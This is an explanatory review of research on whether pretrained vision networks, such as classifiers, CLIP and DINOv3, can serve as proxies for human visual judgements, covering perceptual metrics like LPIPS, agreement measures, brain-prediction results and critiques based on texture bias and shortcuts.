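# Can Pretrained Vision Models Stand In for Human Visual Perception?

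## What it means for a network to stand in for a human viewer

A pretrained vision model is a neural network that has already learned from a large collection of images and that researchers reuse for another purpose, often without further training. One such purpose is to answer simple questions that psychologists and engineers have long put to human viewers, such as which of two pictures looks more like a third. Collecting answers from people is slow and expensive, while a network can produce them in bulk. A network whose output replaces a human judgement is called a proxy.

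Researchers disagree about how far to trust pretrained networks as proxies for human viewers. Some hold that the networks already predict human judgements well enough. Others think networks process images too differently from people, and a third group expects them to be reliable only after further training on human judgements. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how a network produces a "judgement" and what it means for that judgement to agree with a person's.

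### How a network arrives at a judgement

The most familiar pretrained vision model is the image classifier, which takes a photograph's pixels and returns the name of a category. Modern classifiers are deep neural networks, large collections of simple units whose connection strengths (the weights) change during training until the outputs fit the training data. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, date the breakthrough to 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the yearly ImageNet competition. AlexNet had learned from 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. On 50,000 new photographs, its five best guesses all missed the correct label 16.4% of the time, compared with 25.8% for a different kind of program the year before.

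This is supervised pretraining, in which people supply the labels and the network can only choose from their list. Image-text pretraining removes that restriction. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, and jointly trained one network for images and one for text, together called CLIP. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for an image and its own text more similar, and the lists for every wrong pairing in the same batch of 32,768 less similar. Afterwards, a user can write any set of category names and see which name's list is most similar to that of a given photograph. Used this way, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, an older supervised network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled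 photographs that ResNet-50 learned from.

Self-supervised pretraining needs neither labels nor text. In one common version, the network learns to give matching outputs for several crops of the same photograph and to fill in the content of hidden patches. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled up this approach in *DINOv3*. From about 17 billion public Instagram images, they selected 1.689 billion that covered visual subjects evenly, added some smaller collections, and trained a network with 6.7 billion parameters.

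The list of numbers that a network computes for an image is the image's embedding. In the largest DINOv3 network it has 4,096 entries. Embeddings matter here because distances between them serve as measures of similarity, even when nobody trained the network to compare pictures. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two embeddings $x$ and $y$,

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert},$$

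which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Which images end up close together is a by-product of the pretraining, so two networks with the same skill at naming objects can disagree about which objects are alike.

Researchers can therefore get a judgement from a network as a label, an embedding distance or text. Using labels often requires converting one set of categories into another. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared people who chose among 16 everyday categories with networks that had 1,000 narrower ones. To get a network's score for "dog", they averaged its scores over all the dog breeds. Text answers come from vision-language models, which couple an image network to a language model and respond in words to a user's image and question. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how developers often begin with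 CLIP-style pretraining and then attach the language model with additional training.

The way an answer is read from a network can change the result. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave visual grouping tasks to 45 models. For 15 models they used embeddings, adding a small trained readout where a task needed one. For the other 30 they used fixed rules to extract an answer from the model's text. Seven of those 30 were small vision-language models with public weights, and their text answers expressed little of the grouping that the embeddings of related image networks contained. A proxy is therefore a network together with a way of reading it, and testing one way of reading gives little evidence about another.

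### Three everyday substitutions

People who design image compression need to know whether a compressed picture still looks like the original. They measure this with a perceptual metric, a formula or network that scores how different two images look to people. A standard one is LPIPS, which compares a pretrained network's internal responses to the two images. *VLIC* (2025) instead used a vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared its judgments with people's on 5,401 sets of compressed images, each with at least three human ratings.

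In the second substitution, a model judges whether a generated image is good, either overall or in a particular respect. *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (2026) used a vision-language model to rate how authentic a generated image looked as a particular person's content, and compared its ratings with about 6,000 from 20 people. *VisionQ* (2026) asks a model to pick which of several outputs best meets one stated visual criterion, regardless of overall appeal, and scores its choices against those of experts.

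In the third case, the thing being judged is itself part of a neural network. To learn what a unit inside a network responds to, researchers look at the images that activate it most strongly. Sometimes these share an obvious theme, and sometimes they seem unrelated. To measure this, experimenters show people images that activate the unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then ask which of two new images belongs with the strong group. If people usually answer correctly, the unit counts as understandable. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 human responses about such units and offered them for building automated measures. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) then produced a score that needs no human raters and correlates well with the existing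 human measurements.

### Predicting responses and explaining them

Saying that a network can stand in for a human viewer can mean two things, which Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish as using it as a tool and as a model. A tool, like linear regression, is a means to an end and only has to give the right output. A model in their sense is a concrete instance of a theory and is of scientific interest for its own sake. They also distinguish statistical models, which only have to reproduce the mapping from inputs to outputs, from mechanistic ones, which also describe the causal steps in between. They considered the deep networks of 2023 excellent tools but at best statistical models of human vision, because no one could yet explain how millions of connections produce a decision.

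A network that predicts human responses well may still produce them by a different mechanism. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always return the same list but get there by different steps, so their outputs alone can't tell them apart. However, if two systems keep failing on different inputs, they cannot be following the same procedure.

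None of the three substitutions needs the stronger claim. An engineer scoring compressed or generated images wants to know what viewers will say, and how the network predicts it need not matter. In interpretability, the quantity of interest is human understanding, but the score still only has to predict how often people will pick the right image. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a study of AI models as stand-in consumers for testing advertising images, evaluates only inputs and outputs and explicitly makes no claim that the models process images as humans do. Even by this weaker standard, the models failed to reproduce most of the published human effects without extra prompting.

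Researchers rely on the stronger claim when they use a network to draw conclusions about human vision. People also rely on it, less visibly, when they apply a proxy to images unlike any that people have rated. A record of good predictions covers only the kinds of images in that record. For other images, the main reason to expect agreement would be that the network and the viewer rely on similar features. This becomes a practical concern when a system is optimized against a proxy. *VLIC* used the model's judgements as a training signal for a compression system, and Zimmermann and colleagues point out that whatever can be measured at scale can be optimized. Such training will tend to produce images on which the proxy and people disagree, if any exist, and an earlier validation may not have included them.

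### Measuring agreement

Most of the evidence comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates controlled properties of a stimulus to what people report perceiving. Its basic method is the forced choice, in which the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers. In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among 16 categories, so guessing would give 6.25% correct, compared with 50% when there are two options. Forcing an answer removes differences in how willing people are to commit to one, but it also hides real indifference, so *VisionQ* let its human raters answer "cannot tell". Forced-choice accuracy is the share of trials on which the observer picks the correct answer or, where no answer is correct, the one that people picked.

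When the judgements are ratings or distances, researchers compute a correlation instead. A rank correlation of 1 means the proxy puts the items in the same order as people do, and 0 means no relation. In *Visual Personalization Turing Test*, the model's judgements correlated with human ratings at 0.67 overall, 0.75 for newly generated images and only about 0.5 for edited ones. For similarity, researchers can list the distance between every pair of images, once from human judgements and once from embeddings, and correlate the two lists. The number of images then matters as much as the number of people. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) simulated comparisons between two equally good models and found that tests that did not account for the choice of images falsely detected a difference up to 60% of the time.

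Similarity can also be measured with the odd-one-out task, in which the observer must pick the least similar of three items. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone will pick the candelabra. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, gathered 4.70 million such choices from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 kinds of object. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, get a network's choice by computing the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs and taking the item outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. If cat and dog score 0.8 and the other two pairs score 0.3 and 0.2, the network's choice is the candelabra. Odd-one-out agreement is the share of triplets on which the network's choice matches the human one.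 Random guessing would match on a third of triplets.

No network can score perfectly on this task, because people disagree with each other. If the cat and dog are replaced with a knife and a table, opinions divide. If 17 of 25 people choose the table, a network that gives one fixed answer can match at most 17 of the 25 responses. The noise ceiling is the best agreement any model could reach given this variation. For the odd-one-out data, Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a ceiling of 67.22%, estimated from 1,000 triplets with 25 responses each. A network that agrees with people on 50% of triplets is therefore about halfway from guessing to the ceiling. Hebart and colleagues also showed some people the same triplet twice, and the ceiling estimated from those repeats was about 86%. Memory may have inflated that number, because the repeats came soon after the originals, but much of the disagreement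 probably reflects stable differences between individuals, so a network can predict people's responses well in general and still predict a particular person's poorly.

Correlations have noise ceilings too. The usual procedure correlates each person's judgements with the group average twice, once with that person included in the average, which slightly overestimates the ceiling, and once with them left out, which slightly underestimates it. Many papers instead report the score of a single human rater, which a consistent proxy can beat while still being far below the ceiling if individual ratings are noisy. In *VLIC*, both LPIPS and Gemini agreed with the average of the human ratings better than one held-out human did, but individual ratings were noisy because the compressed images were so close to the originals.

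All of these measures can miss a difference in where the errors fall. Suppose a person and a network each name 80 of 100 images correctly. They might fail on the same 20 images, or on 20 entirely different ones, and their accuracy would be the same in both cases. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced for comparing people with networks, measures agreement on which items two observers get right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

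$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

"Observed" is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. "Expected" is the share that would result if the two were independent. With accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ that is $p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$, or, for two observers at 80%, $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. So they agree on 68% of items by chance. If they in fact agree on 76%, then $\kappa = (0.76 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.25$. The range of possibilities for the same pair of accuracies is wide:

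| Images both get wrong (of 100) | Observed agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 76% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0.00 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets $\kappa$, when two observers are equally accurate, as the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently on the rest, to produce the observed agreement. The measure only records whether each response is right or wrong, so a trial counts as agreement even if a person mistakes a cat for a dog and the network labels it a clock. For this reason, Athreya and Malladi also report how often a model gives the same answer as most people, mistakes included.

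Unequal accuracies make $\kappa$ harder to read. If a person is right 75% of the time and a network 95% of the time, $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.27. Even when the person also gets wrong every image the network does, they agree on only 80% of images, against 72.5% expected by chance. If one observer makes no errors and the other makes some, $\kappa$ is zero. The estimate is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 trials the 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in a well-known earlier comparison. They advise at least 1,000 trials per observer, on images hard enough to keep accuracy near 75% and never above 90%.

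## The case that pretrained networks predict human judgements well enough

Most people who use a pretrained network as a proxy make a practical argument. Nobody can ask viewers about every image, so the realistic alternative to a network is usually a hand-made formula. A proxy only has to predict what viewers would say, and networks trained to name objects, or to solve puzzles without labels, often do this better than formulas designed for the purpose. Supporters also cite neuroscience, where the same networks predict activity in the brain's visual areas.

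### From pixel formulas to LPIPS

The simplest formula subtracts two images pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up. It ignores how neighbouring pixels relate, so a blurred photograph gets a small difference score although people see the blur at once. SSIM, the standard hand-made metric since 2004, compares small windows of the two images instead. For windows $x$ and $y$,

$$\text{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)},$$

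where $\mu$ is a window's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that keep the ratio stable. Identical windows score 1. The formula needs no training data, but it compares whatever lies at the same position in both images. If software shifts or warps a picture slightly, the score can drop even when viewers hardly notice.

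By 2018, developers of image-generating software were already measuring the distance between images using features from VGG, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, because it worked well in practice. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) tested whether such distances match human perception. Their metric is called Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS).

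LPIPS puts both images through the same network and reads the responses of several layers, five in the case of VGG. Each layer contains a stack of feature maps, and each map records where in the image one learned pattern appears. At any position, the layer therefore holds a list of numbers, one per pattern. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, subtracts the two images' lists at the same position, multiplies each pattern's difference by a weight, then squares the results and adds them. It averages these sums over all positions and adds up the layers, which leaves a single distance:

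$$D(u, v) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{p} \sum_{k} \bigl( w_{lk}\,(u_{lpk} - v_{lpk}) \bigr)^2$$

Here $u_{lpk}$ and $v_{lpk}$ are the scaled responses to images $u$ and $v$ for pattern $k$ at position $p$ of layer $l$, $N_l$ is the number of positions in that layer, and $w_{lk}$ is the pattern's weight. If every weight is 1, the calculation uses no human data. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of unit length, $\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a, b)$, so this version converts cosine similarity into a distance at each position.

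In the calibrated version, Zhang and colleagues left the network unchanged and learned only the weights from human judgements. For VGG, this meant learning 1,472 weights, although the network has millions of parameters. They kept every weight at zero or above, because a larger difference in a pattern should never make two images count as more alike.

### How LPIPS compares with older formulas and with people

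The human judgements came from a new dataset called BAPPS. People saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two altered versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original, which took about three seconds. Zhang and colleagues collected some 484,000 of these choices. Many alterations were ordinary, such as noise, blur, colour shifts, compression and warping. Others were artifacts from 96 small networks, or the output of real software for enlarging pictures, inserting video frames, sharpening blurred video and colouring black-and-white images. Earlier datasets gathered many ratings of few photographs. The largest, TID2013, has 500,000 judgements but only 25 original pictures. Small patches allowed far more variety and made people less likely to judge by what the picture showed instead of how it looked.

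Viewers can interpret "closer" differently, depending on whether they think colour or sharpness matters more. As a check, Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which each question had a right answer. Viewers saw two patches, one after the other, for a second each, and said whether they were identical. Metrics that did well on the first task also did well on the second, with a correlation of 0.93 across methods.

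Five people judged each test item in the main task, and a metric's score is the share of their choices it matches. If four people chose the left patch, a metric that also chooses it scores 80%. The human benchmark is the score one person would be expected to get against the others. When a fraction $p$ of people prefers one patch, that expected score is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, or 68% for a four-to-one split. The often-quoted human ceiling of about 83% is therefore the expected score of a single rater, and a metric that consistently sides with the majority can beat it. That figure applies only to the artificial distortions.

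| Metric | Artificial distortions | Output of real software | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel difference | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| FSIM, a later hand-made formula | 70.0% | 60.6% | 63.8% |
| Network with random weights | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| Self-supervised network (puzzles) | 76.8% | 63.8% | 68.1% |
| AlexNet, not calibrated | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
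| AlexNet, calibrated | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| One human rater | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

On images produced by real software, SSIM scored about halfway between guessing (50%) and a human rater, and uncalibrated AlexNet about three quarters of the way. The network with random weights did hardly better than the formulas, so most of the advantage must come from training on photographs. The kind of training mattered less. A network trained without labels to reassemble cut-up photographs came close to AlexNet. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the idea that perceptual similarity is a by-product of learning to predict important structure in the world and needs no special mechanism.

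Training on human judgements helped surprisingly little with distortions from real software. Calibration raised the scores of the three classifiers tested by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Retraining all of VGG's weights on the judgements brought it to 81.4% on artificial distortions, almost the human score, but on real software all three networks did slightly worse when fully retrained than when calibrated. This result is important to supporters of off-the-shelf proxies because broad pretraining carried over to new kinds of image better than close fitting to one set of human judgements did. However, it comes from small image patches, and later metrics such as DreamSim do train on human judgements of whole images.

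### Results on other datasets

Networks' advantage over hand-made formulas depends on the test. *PerceptNet* (2019) reports that a version of LPIPS with all its weights tuned on BAPPS reached a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.76 on TID2013, above SSIM's 0.60 but below FSIM's 0.81. On another dataset, LIVE, SSIM and LPIPS were practically tied at 0.95 and 0.96. Zhang and colleagues had also found that FSIM did best on TID2013, with uncalibrated AlexNet close behind. They suspect that formulas do worse on BAPPS because it includes warped and shifted patches. If so, networks are most useful where software moves parts of a picture, and less useful where it only adds noise or compresses.

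*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether perceptual metrics need deep features and proposes a metric based on linear prediction. It also notes that LPIPS-style metrics can agree less with human judgements as the underlying network gets better at classification.

The broadest comparison covers 46 configurations of pretrained networks, none trained on human perceptual data. According to Artemisa's *Deep Learning and Human Perception*, a summary of the work, most of them correlated better with human opinion than SSIM did, and some beat LPIPS and DISTS, two metrics tuned to predict human judgements. Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomas and colleagues (2023) describe a comparison of this kind in *Analysis of Deep Image Quality Models*. They took about 6,000 pairs of original and distorted images from the TID2013 and KADID-10K datasets, measured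 the plain distance between the two images in each pair at every layer of a network, and correlated the distances with the average human ratings. All five classifiers they tested beat SSIM, and the two simplest, AlexNet and VGG-16, also beat LPIPS and DISTS.

Their results disagree with those of Zhang and colleagues on whether training with labels helps. An AlexNet trained with labels predicted ratings better than AlexNets trained only on solving jigsaw puzzles or colouring images, and one trained by grouping similar images did no better than raw pixel differences. Networks trained with labels also did better in the 46-configuration comparison. The datasets differ in image size, distortions and type of judgement, and it is hard to say which difference explains the conflict.

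Agreement with people also depends on which layer is used. In AlexNet and VGG-16, it rose through most of the network and then fell in the last two layers, and in the larger comparison the final layer was generally not the best. Many users take the final embedding by default, which probably makes their predictions of image quality less accurate. Weights tuned to one dataset don't solve this. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues learned weights from KADID-10K and found that they made little difference on TID2013.

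### Predicting the brain's responses

The evidence above all concerns distorted copies of a picture. For other kinds of image, supporters look to neuroscience for evidence that networks and human viewers rely on similar features.

Recognising objects depends heavily on the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Researchers show images to people or monkeys, record the activity in these areas, and put the same images through a network. Because a layer's units don't correspond one-to-one with neurons, researchers commonly compare them in one of two ways. The first is to fit a regression on some of the images that predicts the response at each recording site from the layer's units, then test it on the rest. The second is the pairwise comparison that researchers use for similarity judgements,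 with differences between brain responses in place of the judgements. This method compares only relations between images, so researchers don't have to match units to neurons.

The order of a network's layers also corresponds to some extent to the order of the brain's visual areas. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), shallow layers of vision models best matched early visual areas, and deeper layers best matched later regions. Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, combines many such comparisons. It scores how well a network predicts recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and separately how closely its object recognition performance matches people's.

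Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, asked where the match comes from. They scanned 24 people looking at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places, which gave 1,891 pairs of pictures to compare. They compared the brain data with nine networks of 8 to 201 layers, testing untrained and ImageNet-trained versions of each, with and without fitting to the brain data. Fitting meant reducing each layer to its 100 main directions of variation, reweighting those directions, and then weighting the layers. To avoid overstating the match, they tested the fitted versions on images and people not used for fitting.

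Networks trained on ImageNet accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance, the variance in the brain data that is not due to noise, than untrained networks did. Fitting the networks to the brain data improved the match by a further 124%. After both steps, all nine architectures predicted human inferior temporal (IT) cortex equally well. Storrs and colleagues suggest that the networks' shared structure of many successive layers of small local filters matters more than their differences.

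The size of the fitting effect is a reason for caution about using unmodified networks as proxies. Storrs and colleagues note that a network may have "the right features in the wrong proportions". In their example, two networks both detect oriented edges, but one has equal numbers of units for every orientation and the other has most of its units devoted to a single orientation. The two networks would produce different similarity rankings for the same images. Taking the cosine similarity of two unmodified embeddings keeps the network's own proportions. The brain results therefore support a network with a fitted readout much more strongly than an off-the-shelf distance. For the small patches in BAPPS, new weights changed little, so how much fitting matters seems to depend on the judgement.

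Newer work gives supporters a more general reason to expect networks to match human judgements. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions of how networks represent natural images and found some that recur across different architectures and training tasks. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) took a related approach, breaking down the similarity structure of 162 models into dimensions. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions better predicted both activity in macaque IT and human similarity judgements. Architecture, training data, model size and performance did not explain which dimensions became universal, but the shared ones were easier to interpret and more strongly reflected the content of images.

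Results like these fit the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that networks trained on enough varied data converge on the same representation. Mineault (2026) notes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that proponents of the hypothesis, including Isola, who co-wrote the LPIPS paper, speculate that the brain has converged on this representation too. He regards convergence as the default and is more interested in where it fails.

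### Whether the match rests on texture

A network could predict brain activity well without seeing objects as people do, if the network and the brain activity both contained mostly texture-like features. A texture here is a set of local patterns and how often they occur together, regardless of where they appear in the image. A texture version of a dog photograph has the right fur and colours, but they don't form a dog.

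In 2022 the neuroscientists Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner made images that kept an object's complex features but scrambled their arrangement. People easily picked out the real object among them. Simulated observers could not, whether they were based on recorded responses from the object-selective areas of human cortex or on networks trained on ImageNet. The networks and these cortical areas were therefore similar partly because both did not capture a difference that people could see.

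Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (*Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, 2024) recorded brain waves from 57 people who watched a rapid series of 200 photographs, texture versions of them, and versions with the background removed. They then used five network architectures to predict responses for images and people they had held out. Network features computed from the original photographs predicted people's responses to those photographs only marginally better than features computed from the texture versions, which no longer contained a recognisable object. For all five architectures, the predictions matched the recorded responses most closely when people were looking at textures.

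The design probably favours this result somewhat. Loke and colleagues generated the textures with VGG-19 by preserving statistics of that network's own features, so similar networks will tend to respond to a texture much as they do to its original. Each image also appeared for only a tenth of a second, and scalp recordings are coarse. However, *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and points out that better object recognition does not reliably bring better prediction of neural responses. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* instead attributes the match to how the brain separates a scene into parts. It found that networks with higher categorisation accuracy predicted brain waves worse, and that early layers predicted them better than the deeper layers that specialise in objects.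 On either account, a good fit to brain activity is weak evidence of shared object recognition.

If shared texture features do explain the fit, networks with a high Brain-Score should also group textures as people do. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, checked this for 12 networks. They used 5,640 pictures that human annotators had sorted into 47 classes such as striped, woven and blotchy. For each picture they computed a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly every pair of features occurs together:

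$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_m F^l_{im} F^l_{jm}$$

$F^l_{im}$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $m$ in layer $l$. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table does not record where in the picture each feature appeared. A clustering program then divided the pictures into 47 groups using only these tables, and de Paolis and colleagues measured how much information a picture's group gave about its human label. A perfect grouping would give about 5.5 bits, and the best networks reached about 2.7.

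A network's success at this had no detectable relation to its Brain-Score. The correlation was −0.13 with the overall score, −0.10 with the score for IT and −0.03 with the score for behaviour. With only 12 networks, the 95% confidence interval around −0.13 runs from roughly −0.66 to 0.48, so a moderate positive relation remains possible. The readout may also explain why no relation appeared, since Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found the Gram matrix the worst of their readouts for predicting image-quality ratings. The type of network seems to matter too. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) found that three vision transformers, a newer architecture, predicted human texture recognition better than a convolutional network did. Still, these results don't support using Brain-Score to choose a network for judging textures.

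### Does a texture-like brain count for or against the networks?

Supporters can accept much of the evidence that networks rely on texture and reply that the brain does too. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* varied the shape and texture of objects independently while recording from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaques. When the task was to match one object to another, IT responses grouped objects more by texture than by shape, about as strongly as the networks did. A network with texture-like features would then be a good model of IT, and the texture objection would apply equally to both.

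But viewers' judgements depend on more than the activity of their IT. Jagadeesh (2022), in *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, concludes that visual cortex extracts a complex set of basic features, and that attention and the task at hand select and combine them. The macaque study likewise suggests further computation, perhaps in areas after IT. Visual cortex may also be less uniform than the texture account implies. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used neurons' responses to steer two image generators, one that tends to produce textures and one that tends to produce objects, and found a gradual shift towards the object generator along the ventral stream. The generators differ in several other ways, so the cause of the shift is uncertain.

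Prediction scores may hide differences between the networks, too. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well but performed differently when researchers used them to design images to drive monkeys' neurons to chosen firing levels. This test is harder because the model has to be right about images it helped to create. The same is true of a proxy that someone optimises against.

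Whether a pretrained network can stand in for a viewer therefore depends on the judgement it replaces. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels shows little overall form, so viewers may compare little besides local features, which would help explain why LPIPS works. When a judgement depends on how the parts of an object fit together, people have information that the shared features barely carry. A network that fits visual cortex well may then still disagree with the viewer.

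## The case that networks do not see as people do

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), the best-known critics of networks as models of vision, accept in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that deep networks predict brain activity and human errors better than other models do on the usual test sets. They object to the conclusion that networks therefore work like human vision. In ordinary photographs many features occur together, so a network can predict a person's response from features the person ignores. Only experiments that change one feature and hold the others fixed can separate their effects, and networks fail most of those that Bowers and colleagues review.

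### How the wrong feature can give the right prediction

Features that occur together can hide a difference between a network and a person. Suppose, for example, that people tell bananas from tomatoes by shape and a network does it by colour.

| Picture | Person's answer (by shape) | Network's answer (by colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | Banana | Banana |
| Red tomato | Tomato | Tomato |
| Yellow tomato | Tomato | Banana |
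| Red banana | Banana | Tomato |

The network, which classifies fruit by colour, gives the same labels as people on 96 of 100 pictures when the set contains 48 yellow bananas, 48 red tomatoes, two yellow tomatoes and two red bananas. With 25 pictures of each kind, agreement falls to 50%, no better than guessing. A second network that classifies by shape, as people do, but makes a random mistake on one picture in ten would agree with people on about 90% of either set. Ranking the two networks by agreement on the first set would therefore favour the one that uses colour.

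Real networks do learn such shortcuts. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) added a single pixel to photographs, at a position that depended on the category. The networks learned to classify by the pixel instead of the object, even when people could hardly see the pixel. Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether a network that relies on a shortcut could still look brain-like. They added small patches of pixels to photographs, placing them so that categories with similar responses in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT) also had patches close together. A network trained on these pictures matched the similarity structure of IT about as well as networks that had learned from ImageNet and from the unaltered pictures. The match was worse when the patches were arranged in other ways.

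This proves that a high score is possible without shared features, but not that ordinary networks get their scores this way, since the experimenters planted the shortcut themselves. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their argument only makes the evidence ambiguous, but they cite one finding about ordinary networks. Elmoznino and Bonner found that networks predict visual cortex better when their responses vary along more independent dimensions, regardless of architecture or training. A regression with more dimensions can fit a wider range of data, so some of the success may come from flexibility rather than similarity to the visual cortex.

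Averaging benchmark results can also hide the information that would settle whether networks see as people do. One of the two behavioural studies in Brain-Score altered its images in 17 ways, for example by replacing photographs with line drawings, to find out which features matter. Brain-Score, however, averages the results across all 17. Its rankings were also unstable. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, scores on its two tests for the primary visual cortex correlated at only 0.42, and one network ranked in the top 10 on one test and below 110th on the other. PredNet, a network that learns by predicting the next frame of a video, reproduces some human visual illusions but ranked 177th of 216.

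### Agreement on objects, disagreement on images

Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, looked for where networks and people stop agreeing. They made 2,400 grey-scale pictures, 100 for each of 24 everyday objects, by placing a computer-generated object at a random position, size and angle on an unrelated photograph. This removed one common shortcut, guessing the object from its background. A viewer saw a picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it showed, such as a zebra or a dog. The 24 objects form 276 such pairs.

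The main group of 1,472 people, recruited online, completed 927,296 trials. Five more people did about 53,000 trials each as an independent human comparison. Five macaques did 836,117 trials on touchscreens in their home cages. The networks were six ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to Inception-v3. Rajalingham and colleagues kept the networks' features and trained a new final layer to recognise the 24 objects.

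They compared patterns of difficulty, correcting for noise in the measurements. If $\rho(m,h)$ is the correlation between the network's pattern and the human one, and $\rho(m,m)$ and $\rho(h,h)$ are the correlations between two halves of each one's own data, then

$$\tilde{\rho} = \frac{\rho(m,h)}{\sqrt{\rho(m,m)\,\rho(h,h)}}.$$

A perfect copy of the human group would be expected to score 1, however noisy the data. For single images, the researchers first subtracted the average for the object, so a network got credit only for predicting which camel pictures are hard, not for predicting that camels are harder than zebras. These comparisons used 240 of the pictures, with over 1,400 human trials on each.

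| What the pattern describes | Five other people | Five macaques | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pairs of objects people confuse | 0.94 | 0.77 | above 0.8 |
| Which images of an object are hard | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Which images are hard against a given alternative | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Every classifier did at least as well as the monkeys for pairs of objects but worse for single images. Inception-v3, the most human-like of the six, accounted for about 38% of the explainable variation in difficulty between pictures of an object (the squared correlation), compared with about 59% for the monkeys and 92% for the other people. Roughly half of the variation in human performance across images came from differences between pictures of the same object, which averaging by object discards.

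Rajalingham and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They blurred the edges of the pictures to mimic the retina, changed the final layer, and trained Inception-v3 further on 6.9 million pictures of other objects, generated in the same way as the test pictures. None of these changes significantly improved agreement with people. Training only on the generated pictures reduced agreement, so unfamiliarity with this style of image is unlikely to explain the gap.

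The networks also differed from people in similar ways. The part of a network's pattern that it did not share with the human pattern overlapped by 79% between retrained copies of Inception-v3 and by 70% between Inception-v3 and the other architectures. Averaging several networks would therefore probably do little to cancel out their errors as proxies for people, at least for classifiers trained on the same photographs.

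However, all six networks date from 2012 to 2016, and the more accurate ones agreed better with people on individual images. Later networks trained on far more data, such as CLIP, make more human-like errors. Bowers and colleagues describe the remaining gap as substantial. They report an error consistency with people of only 0.17 for the ten networks then at the top of Brain-Score, tested on images reduced to their edges.

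### Which classic effects networks reproduce

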